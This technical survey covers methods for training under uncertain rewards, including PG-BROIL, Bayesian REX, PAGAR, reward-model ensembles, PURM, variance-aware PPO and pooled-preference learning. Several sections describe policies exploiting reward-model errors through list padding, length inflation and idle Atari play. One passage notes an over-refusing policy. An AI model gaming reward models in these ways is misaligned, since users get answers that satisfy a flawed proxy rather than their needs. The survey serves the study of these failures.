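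One test used a factory machine that ages through four stages. At each stage, the policy either replaces parts or does nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and this chance grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions and used the worst 1% as the tail. With λ = 1, the optimal policy never replaced anything. With λ = 0, it always replaced parts at the last stage and did so at random at the two stages before, which is the same kind of hedge as the coin toss between A and B.

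In a second test, a single demonstration on a grid showed a route that avoided red cells, but not how bad those cells were. The policy for the mean reward function took a shortcut through them. Minimising tail risk (λ = 0) did not always keep the policy out of these unfamiliar cells. With baseline regret it avoided red completely, but with plain return it still crossed one red cell, because some of the sampled reward functions also penalised ordinary white cells heavily and a longer route would have incurred a larger total penalty.

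### One round of PG-BROIL

PG-BROIL uses policy gradients instead of a linear program, so it doesn't need known dynamics or a finite set of states.

1. The trainer runs the current policy and collects rollouts, as in ordinary PPO.
2. The trainer scores each rollout under every candidate R_i. The average score under R_i is an estimate of v_i, the policy's return under that candidate.
3. The trainer finds the threshold σ* that maximises the Rockafellar expression. The expression is piecewise linear with corners at v_1, …, v_N, so it is enough to try those N values.
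4. The trainer estimates a separate advantage Â_(i,t) for each candidate and combines them into one number per action:

   w_t = Σ_i p_i Â_(i,t) ( λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) · 1[v_i ≤ σ*] )

The indicator 1[v_i ≤ σ*] is 1 for candidate reward functions in the tail and 0 for the rest. PPO's clipped objective then uses w_t in place of the usual advantage.

At λ = 1, the bracket equals 1 for every candidate and w_t becomes Σ_i p_i Â_(i,t). This is the advantage under the mean reward function, so the method reduces to PPO on that function. At λ = 0, only the candidates in the tail contribute.

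Consider a policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 50%, 20% and 30%. Its return is 0.665 under r1 and 0.365 under r2, so with a 40% tail σ* is 0.365 and r2 is the tail. (The value 0.665 ties with it in step 3, but would wrongly count both functions as the tail.)

| Answer | Advantage under r1 | Advantage under r2 | w at λ = 1 | w at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.335 | −0.365 | +0.055 | −0.155 |
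| B | −0.665 | +0.635 | −0.145 | +0.245 |
| C | −0.115 | +0.185 | +0.005 | +0.095 |

At λ = 0.5 the best answer is C, but this update raises B the most, because B is the best answer under r2. Once B is probable enough, the policy does worse under r1 than under r2. The tail then switches to r1, and the next updates favour A. Over many updates, the pushes on A and B largely cancel and C gains. This switching is strongest when λ is near 0, where Javed and colleagues found that training could become unstable. They attribute the instability to the indicator, which jumps between 0 and 1. They also tried the entropic risk measure, −(1/α) log E[exp(−αX)], where α is a separate risk setting. Its weights change smoothly, but the results were similar.

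Step 4 has another weakness when one candidate is more probable than the whole tail. With a 5% tail in the example, the worst 5% lies entirely inside r2, so the CVaR term should give r2's advantage a weight of 1, but the formula gives it a weight of 0.4/0.05 = 8. At λ = 0.95 the objective favours A, yet if a policy already gives A 90% of the time, and B and C 5% each, the update would lower A's probability. A trainer can avoid this by counting only the part of a candidate's probability that falls inside the tail.

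### Where the candidates come from

PG-BROIL needs a list of reward functions and their probabilities. For their imitation experiments, Javed and colleagues drew this list with Bayesian REX (Bayesian Reward Extrapolation). *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method, which infers reward functions from recorded behaviour and judgements about which of two recordings is better.

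The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of those judgements under any proposed reward function. Bayesian REX then samples reward functions using Markov chain Monte Carlo. This procedure repeatedly proposes a small random change to the current reward function and accepts or rejects it according to how well the changed function explains the judgements. In the long run, it visits each reward function in proportion to its probability given the judgements.

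The method is fast because only a small part of the reward function changes. A network learns features φ(s) in advance and then stays fixed. The reward is w · φ(s), and the sampler changes only the weights w. The trainer sums the features of each recording once, and can then score the recording under any new reward function with a single dot product. With 66 judgements about an Atari game, the sampler produced 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes on a laptop. Older Bayesian methods must find the best policy for every proposed reward function, which for such a game takes more than ten hours of PPO training per sample.

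Policies trained with PPO on the mean of the sampled reward functions beat the best of 12 demonstrations in all five games tested. In Breakout, for example, the average score was 391, against 32 for the best demonstration. The samples also let Brown and colleagues check whether a low 5th percentile is a sign that a policy is exploiting errors in the reward.

| Game and policy | Predicted mean return | Predicted 5th percentile | True score |
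|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained on the true score | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, takes no action | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward function | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |
| Breakout, never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing keeps the game running until it times out, and many sampled reward functions give a small reward for each step. The mean therefore ranks the useless policy above the competent one, while the 5th percentile ranks it lower. In Breakout, the 5th percentile is the misleading measure, ranking a skilled policy far below one that never plays. The skilled policy reached rows of bricks that no demonstration had hit, so the judgements left open the possibility that hitting them was bad. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked recording of each of these two policies, the 5th percentiles became 289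 for the skilled policy and −13.5 for the idle one. The recordings distinguished an unfamiliar good policy from an unfamiliar bad one, which changing the risk level could not have done reliably.

### Tests with known uncertainty

Javed and colleagues began with tasks in which they specified the distribution over reward functions themselves. In the pointmass task, a simulated object moves to a goal and can take a shortcut through a grey region. Each step there brings an unknown bonus b, which is negative in the bad cases:

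| Bonus b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 5% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The average bonus is +5, so PPO on the mean reward function should favour the shortcut. With the worst 4% as the tail, policies with a high λ went straight through the region, those with λ = 0.45 partly avoided it, and those with a low λ went around it. A step in the region adds 5 to the mean and subtracts 500 from the CVaR, so the bonus alone justifies entering only if λ is above 0.99. Policies that entered at lower values presumably did so to take a shorter path, or had not reached the optimum.

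The policy trained at λ = 0 did worse than the one at λ = 0.2 on both average return and CVaR. Since λ = 0 puts all the weight on CVaR, the lower CVaR must be a failure of training rather than a consequence of the objective. In a similar task, as λ fell, a robot arm less often entered a region with a probable bonus and a possible penalty.

### Tests with learned reward functions

In TrashBot, a simulated robot should collect pieces of trash in a white area and keep out of the grey border. A researcher steered the robot to make demonstrations, and the learner received three pairs of them, each labelled to show which was better. Every candidate reward function was a weighted sum of three yes-or-no features: being in the white area, being in the grey border and picking up trash. The better demonstrations also spent time in the white area, so it was unclear from the data whether staying there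 was valuable in itself.

In Reacher, a simulated arm reaches for a target. The learner received five preference pairs, none of which showed the arm entering a red region, and then trained in layouts where that region sometimes lay between the arm and the target. The candidate reward functions had two features, and their weights for the red region ranged from −1 to +1.

The comparison methods included behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrated actions; GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which rewards the policy for behaviour that a classifier cannot distinguish from the demonstrations; and RAIL, a version of GAIL that avoids bad episodes. In TrashBot, these three methods used only the better demonstration of each pair. All figures in the table are averages per episode.

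| Method | TrashBot: pieces collected | TrashBot: steps in grey border | Reacher: steps in red region | Reacher: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Best-fitting reward function | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Mean reward function | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

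The TrashBot result covers 10 random seeds with 100 test episodes each, and PG-BROIL's standard deviation for pieces collected is only 0.5. Javed and colleagues attribute the gap to the reward for staying in the white area. The best-fitting function gave this a small positive weight, and the mean function gave it about as much weight as trash, so policies could earn reward by staying there. Many of the other candidate functions gave it a negative weight, so staying there lowered the return under the worst reward functions.

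That explanation doesn't establish how much of the gain comes from the objective. All the trash lies inside the white area, so a policy that fully optimised the mean reward function would also collect it. PPO apparently learned a worse policy, and PG-BROIL may have helped by providing a clearer training signal. The experiment used 20 sampled reward functions and an α of 0.95, so the tail, the worst 5%, was a single function. In the one seed analysed, functions with a lower weight on the white area tended to have a higher weight on trash (a correlation of −0.46). Extra weight on the worst function could therefore have directly strengthened the reward for trash.

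In Reacher, the benefit is closer to what the objective is meant to produce. PG-BROIL spent about as long at the target as the policy for the mean reward function, and much less time in the red region. The evidence is weaker, though, with three seeds and standard deviations of 7.2 steps in the region and 60.5 at the target. A third test, on the Atari game Boxing, also used three seeds. With three preference pairs and three features, PG-BROIL averaged 23.9 (standard deviation 13.5), while the five comparison methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7.

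λ is hard to choose in practice, because a trainer who does not know the true reward cannot use the true score to compare values. The TrashBot and Boxing results are for the best λ tried, which was 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, and the Reacher result is for 0.15. The level α matters too, since λ had little effect on behaviour when α was 0.8 or lower. The candidate reward functions in these tests were linear functions of two or three well-chosen features, so the tests do not show that the method would work if every candidate were a large network and all of them shared the same mistake.

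### PAGAR: an adversary chooses the reward function

A trainer may have a set of plausible reward functions but no trustworthy probabilities for them. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method for this case called PAGAR (Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward). Their set contains every reward function under which the expert demonstrations come within a chosen margin of the best possible return. The policy should then minimise its largest regret over the set:

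min_π max_(R in set) [ max_π′ v(π′, R) − v(π, R) ]

Training involves two policies and a changing reward function. PPO trains the antagonist to do as well as possible under the current reward function, so that its return approximates the best possible return. The protagonist, the policy the trainer will keep, learns from its own rollouts and the antagonist's. The reward function then changes to widen the gap between the two policies' returns, with a penalty that keeps it inside the set. Because the method uses regret, adding a constant to one reward function has no effect.

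With r1 and r2 as the set, C has the lowest maximum regret, so PAGAR chooses it, as PG-BROIL does at λ = 0. The two methods choose different policies if r2 has a probability of only 1%. PG-BROIL with a 40% tail then gives A a CVaR of 0.975 and chooses it, whereas PAGAR still chooses C as long as r2 remains in the set. The margin that defines the set therefore matters as much for PAGAR as λ and α do for PG-BROIL. Zhou and Li treat this margin as a setting to tune. They prove that the resulting policy is acceptable for the task if, roughly, the set contains reward functions that rank policies as the task does and some policy has low regret under every function in the set.

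In maze tests, PAGAR learned from 10 demonstrations in one layout and outperformed GAIL and two other imitation methods when training took place in harder layouts. On four simulated robots with a fixed dataset, using four seeds, adding PAGAR to an existing method raised the score on three (from 80.8 to 92.9 on one of them) and left the fourth unchanged at 108.4. Neither experiment compared PAGAR with PG-BROIL, so the results do not show whether PAGAR's adversary works better than PG-BROIL's weighted tail.

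### Recent work on uncertain rewards

Later papers use parts of the same approach. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to uncertainty about what actions do, rather than about the reward. For language models, *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) represents uncertainty about the reward for a partly finished chain of reasoning as a finite set of weighted reward functions, much like PG-BROIL's candidates. It predicts the reward from their weighted average.

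*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats the reward of each answer as random and examines which single number should replace it in the KL-regularised objective. Interpreting that objective as Bayesian inference leads to β log E[exp(r/β)], which is higher than the mean whenever the reward is uncertain. At β = 0.1, it is 0.95 for A, 0.91 for B and 0.55 for C, so even B ranks above C, the safe answer. The entropic risk measure reverses the sign of β, and at a matching strength of 10 it gives 0.09, 0.05 and 0.55. A trainer can compute either number first and then run PPO unchanged. If each answer has its own cautious score, a coin toss between A and B no longer counts as reducing risk, because both answers keep their low scores.

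## Ensembles of reward models in language-model training

In PG-BROIL's experiments, each candidate reward function was a weighted sum of two or three features. For a language model, each candidate is a large network, and trainers usually get several by training the same reward model with different random seeds. The ensemble roughly represents a belief about one true reward function. Its members tend to agree on the reward where the preference data determine it and to disagree elsewhere.

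Reward models trained in the same way can disagree substantially. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models from Google's small language model Gemma-2B, using identical settings and the same roughly 50,000 comparisons. The ten models gave widely varying scores to one answer about who created Superman.

### Over-optimisation

Trainers use ensembles mainly to limit reward over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking. As PPO raises the score from a learned reward model, the true quality of the answers rises at first and then often falls, because the policy starts producing answers that the reward model overrates.

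Selecting the answer with the highest score is enough to cause overrating. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good and a reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. On average, the top-scoring answer is overrated by 3.2. If the trainer instead averages the scores of five models whose errors are independent, this falls to about 1.4.

### Mean, minimum, and mean minus variance

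Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores R₁, …, R_k of one answer into a single reward:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation

The three-answer example corresponds to an ensemble of five in which three members agree with r1 and two with r2.

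| Answer | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A scores highest under the mean, and C scores highest under the other two rules, provided λ is above 0.21 in the variance rule. Those two rules apply caution to each answer separately, whereas PG-BROIL measures risk over a policy's whole return.

The minimum and the variance rule, like PG-BROIL, depend on the constant added to each reward function, which comparisons do not determine. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small penalty to reward-model training that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison toward zero.

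### Tests against an artificial judge

Human judgements are expensive, so Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They then trained much smaller reward models on the labels, most with 44 million parameters, and put five in each ensemble. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could see when the ensemble's score diverged from the gold score, which they treated as the true one.

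The first tests used best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest score. At n = 12,500, ensembles raised the gold score by up to about 30% over single reward models with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with flipped labels. Over-optimisation did not occur with the minimum or the variance rule, but it did occur with the mean when labels were flipped.

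Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO: without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced it but did not remove it. Adding a penalty of strength 0.01 removed it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation required a penalty 20 times as strong, which considerably limited the policy's improvement.

Disagreement among the ensemble's members helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5 times while PPO trained on the mean, but only about 20% under the variance rule with λ = 0.1. PPO on the mean was moving toward answers that only some members overrated. Ensembles of four or five members did about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

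### Errors that all the members share

Later in 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. To test how much the members of an ensemble differ, they pretrained five language models instead of the usual one, varying only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both the summarisation and the dialogue task.

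Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked best. With the largest reward models and best-of-n sampling on summaries of Reddit posts, an automatic judge preferred the summary these ensembles selected to the original policy's in 90% of cases. The rate was 87.3% for ensembles that shared one pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models. The rule for combining the members' rewards mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

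PPO still exploited errors common to every member of the ensemble. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training against the ensemble, the policy gave lists about half the time. Summaries doubled in length on one task. On another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and lost most of their specific numbers.

A simple decomposition explains why none of the rules catches this. Write member i's score as

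R_i(y) = r*(y) + e(y) + ε_i(y)

where r* is the true reward, e is an error that all members share and ε_i is the member's own error. Averaging shrinks the ε terms but leaves e intact, and the variance depends only on the ε terms. If half of the error variance in the earlier calculation were shared, averaging five models would reduce the overrating only from 3.2 to 2.5. In the running example, suppose a fourth answer is a long, padded list that deserves 0.2, but every member gives it 0.8. Its mean and minimum are both 0.8 and its variance is 0, so all three rules choose it.

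Coste and colleagues' gold model was itself a reward model trained on human preferences. If it also overrated lists or long answers, their experiment would have counted these as real improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues measured less reward hacking when the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences than when it was PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those preferences.

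### Other ways to represent the belief

Five large reward models take five times the memory of one, so later work looked for ensembles that need less memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one network three linear output layers, or heads. Under PPO, this reached a gold score similar to that of three separate reward models. The gold score again came from a reward model. Heads on a shared network can also differ even less than the ensemble members that Eisenstein and colleagues found too similar.

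A Bayesian reward model obtains uncertainty from a single network. In the simplest version, the reward is w · φ(y) with fixed features φ(y), as in Bayesian REX. Instead of sampling the weights w, the trainer uses a Laplace approximation, which replaces their posterior with a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting weights. Its covariance matrix S comes from how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from that point. The reward of an answer then has a Gaussian distribution with

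mean m · φ(y) and variance φ(y)ᵀ S φ(y)

where m is the vector of best-fitting weights. The variance is large for answers whose features point in directions that the comparisons rarely covered. It stays small if the network gives a strange answer familiar features, so this method can also miss shared errors.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles and Bayesian reward models on held-out preferences, but does not use the reward models to train policies. Network size and initialisation affected performance most. Most earlier studies started from general language models, and the results suggest that many would have done better starting from a network already tuned for reward modelling.

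Eisenstein and colleagues called for uncertainty measures that depend on an answer's distance from the preference data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) takes this approach to best-of-n sampling by subtracting λα(y) from the reward, where α should be small for typical answers from the policy and large for unusual ones. Such a measure could flag the padded list even though every reward model scores it highly, as long as padded lists are unusual. It would also penalise good answers that are unusual.

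### One formula behind the three rules

The three rules began as heuristics, but *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (June 2026) derives them from a common formula. The formula gives the effective reward r̃(y), the single number that replaces an uncertain reward r. The formula's optimistic and pessimistic branches are the two numbers from the end of the PG-BROIL section. The paper is theoretical and reports no training runs.

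The optimistic branch extends the Bayesian interpretation of the KL-regularised objective, in which exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence for an answer. If r is uncertain, the natural step is to average this weight over the possible rewards. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(y) E[exp(r/β)]. Setting this equal to the usual form, π_ref(y) exp(r̃(y)/β), gives

r̃_opt(y) = β log E[ exp(r/β) ]

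The exponential curves upward, which is why uncertainty raises r̃_opt above the mean.

The pessimistic branch imagines an adversary who replaces the trainer's belief p about the answer's reward with another distribution Q. The adversary wants the expected reward to be low but pays β KL(Q ‖ p) for departing from p:

r̃_pess(y) = min_Q ( E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) )

The solution uses the same algebra as the reward-tilted distribution. Let Q* be p reweighted by exp(−r/β) and normalised. The expression in brackets equals β KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E[exp(−r/β)]. Only the first term depends on Q, and it is zero when Q = Q*, so

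r̃_pess(y) = −β log E[ exp(−r/β) ]

The rules of Coste and colleagues follow from this formula. As β grows, departing from p becomes too expensive for the adversary, and r̃_pess approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the worst possible reward, which gives the minimum. Between these limits, the formula expands into

r̃_pess = mean − variance/(2β) + (terms in the skewness and higher moments)

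Stopping after the second term gives the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). If the belief is Gaussian, the later terms are zero and the rule is exact, so it suits Bayesian reward models.

At β = 0.1 and with a uniform reference policy, the example gives:

| Answer | Pessimistic reward | Gaussian rule | Optimistic reward | Optimal probability, pessimistic | Optimal probability, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
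| A | 0.09 | −0.60 | 0.95 | 1% | 59% |
| B | 0.05 | −0.80 | 0.91 | 1% | 40% |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 98% | 1% |

For A, the adversary moves nearly all the weight to r2, under which A's reward is 0, and incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log(1/0.4), or about 0.09. The optimistic policy almost never gives the safe answer C. It gives A and B in nearly the same proportions as the probabilities of r1 and r2, as if it drew a reward function at random and then optimised it.

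The Gaussian rule gives A a value of −0.6, although neither candidate reward function gives it less than 0. A's reward is either 0 or 1, which is far from Gaussian, so the approximation is inaccurate when β is small. At β = 1, both formulas give A a value of 0.48.

Both methods choose C in this case, but the Gaussian rule can also rank a clearly better answer below C. An answer worth 2 under r1 and 0.6 under r2 is better than C under both reward functions, and its exact pessimistic reward is 0.69, above C's 0.55. The Gaussian rule gives this answer −0.91 because it penalises the spread between 0.6 and 2, even though both values are good.

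*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* recommends the Gaussian rule as the default for small ensembles. With five members, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%, and higher moments are even harder to estimate. The exact formula is sensitive to a single very low score when β is small. For heavy-tailed distributions, the paper suggests CVaR instead. For simplicity, it uses the same β for the adversary and the policy's KL penalty, although how much a trainer distrusts the reward and how far the policy may move are separate decisions.

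### PURM: a reward model that outputs a distribution

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train one network, PURM, to output a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer's reward. To predict a comparison, they draw the reward gap z from a Gaussian with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂², and average the Bradley–Terry probability σ(z) over the draws. Training maximises the probability of the recorded choices. A smaller spread raises that probability when the means are in the right order, and a larger spread raises it when they are in the wrong order. The network therefore learns large spreads for the kinds of comparison it tends to get wrong.

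PURM does not use s directly as its measure of uncertainty. It uses the overlap between an answer's reward distribution and those of other answers. For two answers, the overlap is

√( 2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²) ) × exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)) )

which is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions far apart. The uncertainty u(y) is the average overlap with up to 10,000 recent answers, and PPO receives μ(y) − λu(y) as the reward.

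In the main test, the reward models had 8 billion parameters and the policy had 3 billion. Half of the preference data was used to train PURM and the methods it was compared with, and the other half to train a separate reward model that served as the judge. With an ordinary reward model, the judge's score began to fall after about 1,500 PPO steps. An ensemble of five delayed this slightly. With PURM, the score peaked higher than with any other method tested and began to fall at about 3,000 steps. Most of the benefit came from the penalty, since PURM without it (λ = 0) was only slightly better than an ordinary reward model. At λ = 100, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

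In one example of this failure, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model was asked how much alcohol a person can drink per day and responded that the question was inappropriate. Given the same question, the policy trained with PURM discussed safe limits.

The judge was trained on the same kind of data as PURM, so it may share PURM's errors, and the test would not reveal them. The overlap measure also leads to a smaller penalty for an answer with a spuriously high score, unless its spread is also large. If all spreads are 1, an answer whose mean matches that of the others has an overlap of 1 with them, while an answer scored 4 points higher has an overlap of only 0.14.

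The measure u also does not separate noisy labels from missing data. When Sun and colleagues reversed some of the training labels, u rose until half were reversed and then fell. On unfamiliar material such as mathematics and Japanese text, u was 48% to 110% higher than on ordinary chat. If the distribution represents a belief about one true reward, only unfamiliarity is clearly a reason for caution, because the reward may still be well known from noisy labels if there are enough of them.

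### Charging more for moving toward uncertain answers

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the mean reward r̂ as it is and use the variance σ² to scale the KL penalty. Their method, variance-aware PPO, maximises

E_π[ r̂(y) ] − β E_π[ σ²(y) log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ]

The penalty for raising an answer's probability is then larger if its reward is uncertain. The paper gives the optimal policy as proportional to π_ref(y) exp( r̂(y)/(βσ²(y)) ), but this cannot be exact when σ² varies between answers. Adding 5 to every reward changes the policy that the formula gives, even though the best policy under the objective stays the same. Setting the derivative to zero shows that a constant must be subtracted from r̂ before dividing by βσ², chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1.

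In the example, A and B have a variance of 0.24 and C has none. If β is set so that βσ² is 0.1 for A and B, the same KL strength as before, the optimal policy gives A 20%, B 3% and C 77%. The ordinary penalty gave 57%, 8% and 35%. But if βσ² falls to 0.024, A gets 98%. The method slows the policy's shift towards an uncertain answer, but the answer with the highest mean reward still wins if the penalty is weak enough. Under the pessimistic reward at β = 0.1, C would win even without a KL penalty.

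Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with their method for each of seven combinations of language model and reward model. In one combination, the policy was GPT-2, the ten Gemma-based reward models gave the mean and variance, and a larger reward model evaluated the results.

| GPT-2 with ten reward models | Ordinary PPO | Variance-aware PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean judged reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
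| Variance between trained policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Share of policies worse than the reference policy | 29% | 5% |

The means are statistically indistinguishable, so the benefit is a lower risk of making the model worse. The same pattern held in the other six combinations, though in one the share of worse policies fell only from 48% to 41%. Those six are weaker evidence about real reward models because the noise was simulated and the method was given its exact size. A large language model assigned each answer a range of scores, the training reward was drawn at random from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true score. The gain also depended on uncertainty varying between answers. The variance of ordinary PPO was 4.5 times that of the new method when scores ran from 1 to 100, but only 1.8 times when they ran from 1 to 10.

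The ordinary version penalised every answer with strength 1, while the new one used strength σ². Some of the lower variance may come from staying closer to the reference policy. Staying closer is not always safer in the long run. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on fixed data can make reward hacking worse when the policy later trains on its own answers.

### One number per answer

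The ensemble rules, the effective reward and PURM all reduce a distribution to one scalar per answer before PPO computes an advantage, so PPO runs unchanged. Variance-aware PPO also needs the variance, but the scaled penalty can go into the reward just as an ordinary KL penalty can. Reducing the distribution to a scalar discards the information about which reward function favours which answer. At β = 0.1, for example, A and B look similarly poor, although each is ideal under one of the candidate reward functions.

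GRPO can magnify errors in the scalar reward. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, illustrate this with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A good short answer gets a reward of 8, and a padded one that the reward model cannot score reliably gets 20. The group average is 9, so the good answer has an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. They propose a reward model that predicts a range for each reward, and a version of GRPO that gives answers with wide ranges less weight in the update.

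All these corrections need calibrated uncertainty, meaning the stated spread matches the size of the actual errors. If an ensemble's variance is four times too small, the Gaussian rule subtracts a quarter of what it should. Coste and colleagues tuned λ, which can partly compensate for such an error, but fixing λ at 1/(2β) rules this out. Ordinary preference data make calibration harder, because a choice that annotators would make 51% of the time and one they would make 99% of the time can receive the same label. Recording how confident the annotators were would preserve the difference.

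Pan and colleagues calibrate their reward ranges on held-out data, widening them until they contain the recorded reward in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. This coverage is guaranteed only for new answers that resemble the held-out ones. PPO and GRPO move the policy away from those answers during training, so the ranges can become unreliable just as the policy begins to exploit the reward model's errors.

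## MaxMin-RLHF and other methods for people who want different things

Ensembles represent uncertainty about one true reward function. But if 60% of a model's users have the reward function r1 and 40% have r2, both functions are correct. For reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in this case, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) propose a method in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They learn a reward model for each group, then train the policy to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. The method is meant to address the problems caused by pooling everyone's comparisons.

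### What a reward model learns from pooled comparisons

Trainers usually fit one reward model to the comparisons of all annotators, and its input does not include who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that the learned reward then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to represent any function. The Borda count of an answer a is

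BC(a) = average over all answers b of P(a random annotator prefers a to b)

where comparing an answer with itself counts as one half.

Suppose that annotators in the running example always choose the answer with the higher reward. A then beats both B and C 60% of the time, and C beats B 60% of the time. The Borda counts are 0.57 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.43 for B, so PPO on the learned reward gives A, as it does on the mean reward function. If C's reward rises to 0.65 for everyone, C has the highest mean, so PPO on the mean reward function gives C. PPO on the learned reward still gives A, even if C's reward rises to 0.99, because nobody's ranking has changed and the Borda counts stay the same.

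Noisy choices preserve some of the lost information, because an annotator who is nearly indifferent picks almost at random. If each group follows the Bradley–Terry model, C has the highest Borda count at 0.65. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the mean rewards from comparisons alone. In their example, most users of an assistant for college applicants come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. Pooled training makes the assistant mention the grants less, although the students who need them lose far more than the others gain.

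Known faults of voting rules also apply here. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists sensitivity to clones, or near-copies of an option. If the comparisons include a copy of C worth 0.54 to everyone, all annotators prefer C to the copy, which raises C's Borda count to 0.63, against 0.58 for A, and C wins. Annotators can also gain by lying. If the 40% with r2 claimed to prefer C to B, C would win and they would get 0.55 instead of 0.

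Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer. One version outputs a mean and a standard deviation, much like PURM, but the standard deviation is meant to capture disagreement that would persist with unlimited data. They tested DPL on a dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, so the hidden context was the labelling instruction rather than a difference between people. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to give harmful answers. With the better version of DPL, scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

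DPL describes each answer separately, so it does not record which people like which answers. In the running example, it can show that opinions of A and B vary widely, but not that the people who love A are the ones who find B worthless.

### Preferences that no reward function fits

Pooling can also create a cycle. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X and Z > X > Y. Two thirds of people then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. To match these shares, the Bradley–Terry model needs a reward gap of log 2 at each step of the cycle. These gaps would add up to 3 log 2, but reward gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward, so PPO gets no signal for choosing among them.

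Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle with these shares to show that a more detailed reward model can make the problem worse. A reward model first computes features of an answer and then turns them into a score. Let p be the true share of people who prefer one answer to another, and let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that look the same to the model. The model's loss above the theoretical minimum is then the average over pairs of

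KL( p ‖ p̃ ) + KL( p̃ ‖ σ(reward gap) )

The left-hand term measures the loss from treating different answers as the same, and finer features reduce it. The right-hand term measures the loss from forcing the remaining preferences into a single scale, and finer features can increase it by exposing cycles that coarser features hid. In tests on synthetic data and on people's ratings of jokes and sushi, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

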